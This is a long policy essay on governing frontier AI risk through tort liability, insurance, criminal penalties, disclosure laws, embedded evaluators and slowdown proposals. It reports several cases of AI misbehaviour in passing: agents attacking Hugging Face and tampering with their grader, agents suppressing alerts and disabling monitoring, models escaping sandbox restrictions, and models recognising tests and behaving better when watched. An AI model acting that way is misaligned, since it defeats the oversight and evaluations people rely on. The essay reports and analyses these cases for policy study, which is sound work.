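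American law would not allow that award today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles: claimants must prove negligence, and the law tightly limits punitive damages. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and many cap the amount. The Supreme Court has added constitutional limits. In 2003 it struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. Four years later it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

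Weil can cite a 1993 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants developers to pay for the risk even without bad faith. A legislature can't repeal the constitutional limits on punitive damages, but it might avoid them by charging developers a fee for the risk instead.

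Someone would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that outside evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, estimate the chance that the model is capable of each and the chance that it would do it, and add up the expected harm. Juries would then choose a figure within the range a reasonable person could have reached. That range is very wide. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), while Sacks calls the alarm a panic.

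When the estimated risk is large, the formula can also produce a sum the developer can't pay, which is the problem it is meant to solve. If each life is valued at $10 million and only people alive today are counted, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to $80 billion. A one-in-100,000 chance comes to $800 billion, which a developer with $100 billion can't pay. The formula therefore works best for catastrophes that are very unlikely.

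The most serious weakness, which Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024), is that a court would have nobody to award punitive damages to if a catastrophe came without smaller warning cases. This might happen if a capable system behaved well until it could do great harm. In a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that developers might suppress the warning cases without making a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore gives great weight to EP. But a jury can apply EP only if experts know which precautions would prevent a catastrophe as well as the warning cases, and researchers are still trying to find that out.

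The attack on Hugging Face, the clearest warning case so far, shows another gap. Hugging Face may be unable to recover its losses under existing law, and courts generally award punitive damages only to someone who has won an underlying claim. A developer could thus have a serious near miss and pay almost nothing. Weil's scheme would need both the wider liability in the bills before Congress and higher punitive damages.

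### What insurers can check

Insurance could make the developer pay for the missing $200 billion in advance. If the developer had to insure against the whole $300 billion disaster, a fair premium would be $3 billion without the safeguard and $1.5 billion with it. It would save $1.5 billion by spending $1 billion, so it would install the safeguard. But it is unlikely to buy such a policy voluntarily, because two-thirds of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

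In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory cover tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. If an insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had installed the safeguard, installing it wouldn't lower the premium, and the developer would no longer have even its own $100 billion at stake. In his 1986 article, Shavell noted that an insurer can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well the plant trains its operators.

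An insurer can check whether a developer isolates its test agents and guards its models against theft. It will find it much harder to judge whether a model would misbehave once released, because it will rarely know more about the model than the company that trained it. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to CNA's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*.

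### What insurers will sell

The insurance that developers are known to hold is tiny compared with the harms they describe. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. That is a thousandth of the cost of the disaster in the example. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*, which summarises the report, adds that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money or creating its own insurance company. Either would help OpenAI pay ordinary claims, but the money would still be mostly its own.

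Insurers are withdrawing cover from businesses that use AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, has produced forms that exclude harm from generative AI, and that the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, so the count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

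Cyber insurance policies leave a different gap because they usually exclude physical injury, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* explains. After an attack on a hospital, such a policy might pay to rebuild the computers but not for a patient's death.

Other insurers are selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured companies against declining AI performance since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats. They relied on insurers' public statements, so their results describe advertised cover, and an insurer might still contest a particular claim.

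Disasters are harder to insure because many losses would occur at once. A car insurer can predict its costs because most crashes are unrelated, but a fault in one frontier model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the one truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

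Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on technical standards. They cite as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. But they don't think ordinary policies can cover the loss of control of an AI system or a biological attack. They suggest covering those risks through a mutual insurer for frontier developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Until such arrangements exist, they advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models.

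Weil would make insurance compulsory. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk, he planned to propose that the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Requiring more cover than anyone will sell would amount to a ban, while requiring only what insurers already offer would leave the largest harms uncovered. With a requirement between the two, an insurer could refuse to cover a model until the developer had made it safer, which would give a private company much of the power that Sacks doesn't want a federal agency to have. Shavell (2005) notes that such requirements can also shut out companies that would do more good than harm but can't afford the premium. In AI, those companies would often be start-ups.

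### The example of nuclear power

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance for each large reactor with $500 million of government cover, and limited the owner's liability to the total.

Owners have since taken over the government's share. Today each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner of a large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which adds more than $13 billion. The owners aren't liable for anything beyond that, but Congress has promised to take whatever further action it considers necessary to compensate the public, which could mean using taxpayers' money. Insurers paid about $71 million after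 the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has yet required the shared contributions.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) considers the arrangement a success and recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI. He expects insurers to study the risks and press developers for safer designs, although he doesn't claim that they could fully replace regulators. The shared contributions might work especially well for AI, because if Google had to help pay for a disaster that OpenAI caused, it would have a financial reason to ask how OpenAI tests its agents.

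The $14 billion liability cap made sense for electric utilities that had far less than that to lose, but it would be a mistake for the largest developers. Under the cap, halving the risk would be worth $70 million to the developer with $100 billion, down from $500 million, so the developer would skip even more safeguards than it does without any insurance scheme.

The public would bear the losses that a developer could not pay for. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation can shift losses to the public while companies keep the profits. Charging developers for the risk would partly address this problem. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge fees, and return the money to the industry for research on reducing the risk. The paper also acknowledges that governments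 could not pay damages for an existential disaster either.

The nuclear industry's safety record is not evidence that liability and insurance can replace official approval, because the industry has never relied on insurance without licensing. When Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, three years before it limited their liability, it required them to hold a federal licence. Inspectors still supervise every reactor.

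### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is the first frontier developer to describe these problems at length in a document that securities law requires. The 261-page draft prospectus for its share sale, which reporters saw in September 2026, had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, according to CNA. Anthropic wrote in the draft that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the version published on 26 October, it acknowledged that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

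Anthropic also told investors in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the company might face large uninsured losses, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. By Anthropic's account, then, the massive liability that Sacks warns developers about could exceed what anyone would insure.

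The draft also set out plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, about 80% of it reportedly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the commitments in the public version at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts and would normally share what was left with the victims, so the $131 billion on hand would cover much less of the victims' losses.

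Such admissions, like the risk reports that developers publish, could strengthen later lawsuits by showing that a danger was foreseeable. A claimant who wants punitive damages usually has to show that the company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, and Anthropic has described several dangers in writing. Its specific admissions are the most useful, such as its disclosure, quoted by Bloomberg Law, that models had been "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", or escaping the limits of a test environment.

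A general warning about humanity's future would help a claimant much less. The claimant would still have to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Anthropic could also reply that it disclosed the danger because the law requires a prospectus to include material risks, even those that executives needn't discuss in interviews. The warnings also protect Anthropic from its shareholders, who will find it harder to complain that they weren't told of the risk. Even with better evidence, victims of a $300 billion disaster would have no more money to collect.

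### Prison for executives

Shavell pointed out in 1986 that the threat of prison under criminal law may deter people who would take the same risk if they could lose only their assets. This should be especially true of the head of a frontier developer, who might accept a 1% chance of bankrupting the company but not a 1% chance of spending years in prison.

The essay on drunk driving in Common Dreams applies this to Altman, Musk and their peers. Legislators punish drunk driving because it makes accidents much more likely, and the essay argues that executives who test dangerous systems without proper safeguards should be treated the same way. The other Common Dreams essay, which calls for Congress to postpone Anthropic's share sale, proposes making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override a safety finding, and barring the company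 and its insurers from paying on their behalf.

American courts have occasionally imprisoned executives over dangerous products. In 2015, after a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths, a judge sentenced the former head of a peanut company to 28 years for knowingly shipping contaminated food. Food law can also hold executives criminally liable for violations they had the authority to prevent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning.

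No federal statute places a similar duty on the heads of AI companies. Under most other criminal laws, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. This is difficult because hundreds of researchers and managers share responsibility for a model. In 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

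The threat of prison could also make companies less safe. If overriding a safety finding were a crime, executives might prefer that nobody write one. Prosecutions could also be politically motivated. According to the essay on drunk driving, Trump's Justice Department would use any prosecution to extract a payoff. State prosecutors, whom the essay favors, could also be selective about whom they charge.

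Criminal penalties, like a company's assets, have an upper limit, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to impose them. Criminal law can avoid these problems only by punishing the risk before the harm occurs, as drunk-driving law does. But drivers know the legal alcohol limit in advance, and police can test them at the roadside. To write an equivalent law for AI, legislators would have to define which tests are too dangerous to run and which safeguards to require, then find people with enough access to the laboratories to check compliance.

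## Published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits

Six employees of an outside evaluator have worked from Anthropic's offices since October 2026, and laws in California and the European Union require developers to disclose how they manage dangerous models. Marcus, Kornbluh and others who want to supplement liability mostly want measures like these. Such measures can prevent some harm directly and make lawsuits more effective, although a badly written audit law would make lawsuits less effective.

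### What disclosure adds to a lawsuit

The developer in the earlier example skips a $40 million month of testing because it expects to pay for only half the harm, so waiting would save it just $30 million. If a new law required it to keep records of its tests and report its failures, victims could use those records to prove their case. If this raised the developer's chance of having to pay to 75%, waiting would save it $45 million, so it would wait, even though the harm is the same as before.

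Records matter because negligence depends on what a company knew or should have known. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack draws much of its evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI reported the 80 or more incidents in the complaint to the attorney general's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

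The case also shows that candour can hurt a company in court. OpenAI points to its published reports as proof that it took the problem seriously, while the state uses its disclosures against it. If honest reporting mainly brings lawsuits, companies will write less down. A legal duty to report reduces that temptation by making silence risky too. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring federal accident investigators' reports from evidence in damages suits, although claimants can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

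Published safety plans give juries evidence of industry standards, which courts weigh when judging whether a developer took reasonable care. Plaintiffs can also use a plan against the company that wrote it. In the hospital case, if the developer had promised to screen requests and then switched the screening off, the family's lawyer would probably begin with that promise. Courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard, partly to avoid penalizing companies for promising more than the law requires. Even so, the lawyers who draft these plans know that a breach is harder to prove when the promise is vague.

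A safeguard carries more weight in court if a statute requires it, because many states treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. But the claimant must still show that the breach caused the harm. A missing safeguard may have let the criminal into the hospital's computers, but the failure to publish a web page almost certainly did not.

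Audits can also help without a lawsuit. An audit in June that found the gap in the isolation of OpenAI's agents might have prevented the attack in July. If several auditors reported in a common format, businesses could compare different developers' agents, which Zuckerberg's argument about customers requires.

### When a passed audit becomes a shield

A company that follows every safety rule can still lose in court. Judges generally let juries treat compliance as evidence of care, but the jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. A favourable audit would count in much the same way, and the claimant might argue that the auditors never saw the version of the model that caused the harm.

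Legislators can give an audit much greater force. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. In spring 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for the largest disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

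Such protection is defensible because developers are more likely to submit to a demanding audit if they get something in return, and because a jury that has just heard about a disaster may judge their precautions too harshly. But if a certificate removed all liability, the extra month of testing would no longer save the developer anything in damages, so it would wait only if the certifier insisted. It would also have no legal reason to spend money on dangers it discovered after certification, and it would have a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

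A law could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let the claimant rebut this by proving that the developer misled its auditors or ignored a later warning. That would reward developers for a good audit without deciding every case in advance. There is no such law, but Anthropic has written in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". This principle is welcome, but it wouldn't stop the company's lawyers from showing a jury a favourable report.

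### State and European laws

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties. New York and Illinois passed their own laws after SB 53. The table compares them with two California bills and the European rules for general-purpose models.

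| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside audit | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
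| California SB 813 (bill, early version) | Developers that volunteer | Meet the standards of a licensed private body | Certification by that body | Loss of certification | Not in force |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Enrol with the state; keep records; avoid conflicts of interest | Regulates auditors but doesn't require audits | None for developers | Not in force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
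| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety and disclosure rules for frontier models | Annual, by an independent auditor | Civil penalties | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; for the most capable, test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | No routine audit, but the European Commission can evaluate models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

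Only SB 53 and the European duties are in force in December 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

SB 53 gives victims of an AI accident no new claim for damages. Only California's attorney general can seek its penalties, but the law preserves existing remedies, so the hospital and the patient's family could sue as before. The only new right to sue is for employees whose employer punishes them for reporting serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives victims no new claim. Tam's summary of the Illinois law mentions neither a new right to sue nor any protection from lawsuits. The early version of SB 813 is the only measure in the table that would clearly have limited claims against developers,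 since AB 1405 concerns the auditors.

The AI Act doesn't create a claim for damages either, but it can strengthen one, because skipping a compulsory test could trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. The Act's penalties are also much larger than California's. A fine of 3% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, while SB 53's $1 million penalty is trivial for any frontier developer. A voluntary European code adds outside evaluation in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

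SB 53 may also not cover the incidents that most worry people now. Its loss-of-control category covers cases that cause death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused neither, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's two claims against OpenAI, public nuisance and unfair competition, rest on laws much older than SB 53.

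### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Congress has considered a national version of these laws. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and developers could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Leading House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

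Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger companies. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The very largest would also have to hire licensed verification organisations to assess their safety work continuously. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for the plans and license the verifiers.

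The bill doesn't require anyone's approval before a release, so it stops short of the "FDA for AI" that Sacks opposes. The fiercest argument has been about section 9(b), which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said in the summer that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

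On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor by letting states keep or pass laws that protect people better than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text has not appeared. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

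Technology companies want one set of rules because complying with fifty is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and most of the bills it counted don't concern frontier safety. The laws in the table cover a few very large companies and impose similar requirements on them.

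Opponents of preemption don't trust Congress to keep a national rule up to date, and want states to be able to act when it doesn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A federal minimum that states could exceed would answer the opponents' main objection, although courts might have to decide which of two rules is more protective. For example, it is hard to say whether Illinois's annual audit is more protective than the continuous assessment in the FRONTIER Act.

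Claims for damages might not all survive. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the June draft expressly preserved state laws of general applicability. These would ordinarily include negligence and product liability, which apply to every business. Section 9(b) of the July bill is less reassuring. In the medical-device case of 2008, the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" to include the duties that juries enforce. A developer could argue that a verdict faulting it for too few audits, or for poor disclosure of a risk, also imposes a new "obligation". Claims that the model's design was defective would be safer, because section 9(b) doesn't mention design.

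Trahan's floor would protect lawsuits better, since a tort claim that demands more care than the federal rule is presumably a more protective state law. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by expressly preserving claims for damages, but even that might not save every claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though the relevant federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The suit conflicted with a rule under that statute that let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. Keeping product liability, as Sacks wants, therefore depends on the technical rules as well as the preemption clause.

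As of early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The administration prefers voluntary commitments, and on 29 September Trump signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Because the accord is voluntary, people on both sides of the dispute over a slowdown were able to sign it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump has praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing".

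The accord carries no fines, unlike SB 53. Each company can choose its own auditor because the accord doesn't involve the government licences found in the FRONTIER Act. It also leaves state law and the right to sue alone, which should please Sacks. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. A company that advertised independent checks but never carried them out could face a claim for deceptive business practices, much as California now accuses OpenAI of misleading people about the safety of its testing.

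### What an embedded evaluator sees

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as the first step of a larger plan, that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

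Anthropic began with METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's six embedded employees have company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fixed the categories for redaction in advance, and that METR's other staff can't see the team's work, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

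These terms are better than evaluators had reason to expect. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

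After a serious incident, a company often asks its lawyers to direct the investigation, partly to keep the results out of court. If Anthropic did so, the exclusion of privileged information might prevent the evaluators from examining the incident when the public most needed their account of it.

Six people also can't examine everything. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and warns that they may spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish its findings.

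OpenAI moved later and more cautiously, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers, depending on the project. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models while they train.

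Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

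Mowshowitz sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He seems right, since four short projects with selected materials are quite different from a standing team with the access employees have. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase and says longer engagements will follow.

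Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this. But former colleagues who believe it may keep quiet, and METR and Apollo could then learn much less, even with generous formal access.

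### Who pays the evaluators

Most of METR's critics focus on its connections to Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it is funding its work at Anthropic itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

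Both accounts can be true, because a grant-maker with personal ties to an AI company is not an AI company. METR hasn't always been fully independent either. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it acknowledged that developers had given it free computing power for research.

METR's publications are better evidence of its independence than its origins are. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to publish that. The review doesn't prove that METR will be as blunt when a finding could delay a product worth billions, and a critic could still say that METR shares Anthropic's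 general view of AI and so looks for the dangers that Anthropic expects.

The contract with Accenture, a consulting company, raises a plainer conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluations by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The fee is not public. The American Conservative puts it at $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's announcement gives $1 billion as the minimum each company expects to invest in building capacity for such work. Anthropic concedes that in the long run the money for evaluations should come from a common pool or from government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that no standards for the work exist yet.

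On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should have no other significant business with the developers it examines. Accenture makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's model, Claude. Its business with Anthropic therefore appears to be significant.

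Experience with pollution audits suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool, and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Re-checking would work less well for AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring emissions. Random assignment and pooled payment would still be easy to copy, but neither the accord nor Anthropic's contract with Accenture includes them.

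### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest auditor with unlimited access has to rely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found signs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspecting a test in about 13% of automated scenarios, and that the model once told its evaluators it thought they were testing it. The 13% includes only scenarios with visible signs, and a model could recognise a test without showing it. A model that suspects a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so the results can make it look safer than it is.

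That model is old by the field's standards, and newer ones are more capable. Anthropic has warned investors about the same difficulty, which suggests that the company has not solved it. In a related problem, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to interfere with the system grading their work. According to California's complaint, OpenAI published research in November that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

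METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two earlier models carried a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. The reviewers said afterwards that such methods would no longer be enough once models could subvert their evaluations. They also said they had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer determined to game the review could have done so.

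Embedded access helps with both weaknesses. An evaluator inside the company can study how a model behaved over months of ordinary work, when there were fewer cues that it was being tested, and can check the developer's answers against its records. Apollo plans to use such access at OpenAI to investigate whether models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. Goodfire's research on models' internal workings might reveal signs that a model is treating a task as a possible test, even when its output doesn't mention this, although such methods are still at an early stage.

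This problem makes a legal shield for certified models harder to defend, because a model could be certified for good behaviour that it shows only during testing. It also weakens the case for relying on audits alone. An evaluator may have to report that nobody can tell how a model will behave after release, and no American law in force requires the developer to delay release until its behaviour can be predicted.

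## Proposals for a coordinated or government-ordered slowdown

Several proposals would create such a duty, and some would also limit how quickly developers may move from one model to the next. Their supporters all call for a slowdown but want to slow different things.

| Proposal | What it would slow | What triggers it | Who decides | How compliance is checked | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
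| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Building superintelligence | Applies at once | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| AI employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the tools to pace automated AI development | A later decision | Governments | Tools still to be developed | Not specified |
| Amodei's September essay | Improvement of frontier models | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Companies first, then governments | Embedded evaluators | Safety work catching up |
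| Amodei's November essay | Use of new models to build their successors; unsafe training and releases | A much more capable model, or a capability threshold | A qualified agency | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days, extendable; for thresholds, matching progress on safety |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and, for a time, all advanced AI development | Passage of the law | A new federal department | Monitoring at every stage | The pause ends once rules and reviews exist; the ban is permanent |
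| AI Kill Switch Act | A system already running | A serious incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Audits, system data and inspections | No time limit |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release of an unsafe model | A government finding that it is unsafe | Government and federal courts, roles unsettled | Government auditors | Unsettled |
| Cantwell's framework | Release of models that could cause catastrophe | Readiness for release | Federal standard-setters and independent auditors | Audits and continuous testing | Passing the audit |

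### What "pacing" means

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people from across the US frontier developers have signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The signers asked the government to back international work on ways to control how fast AI automates its own development, including the rules and technical methods this would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want these controls to be ready before anyone has to decide whether to use them. Fist and Khan are unsure how large the danger is, but they also favour preparing now, through measures that would have little downside if the fears proved overblown.

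Amodei's September essay went further and called for the slowing to begin. He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it; it does not mean halting training or technical progress. His first step was to embed those evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance could be verified. He did not expect Congress to move quickly, so he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

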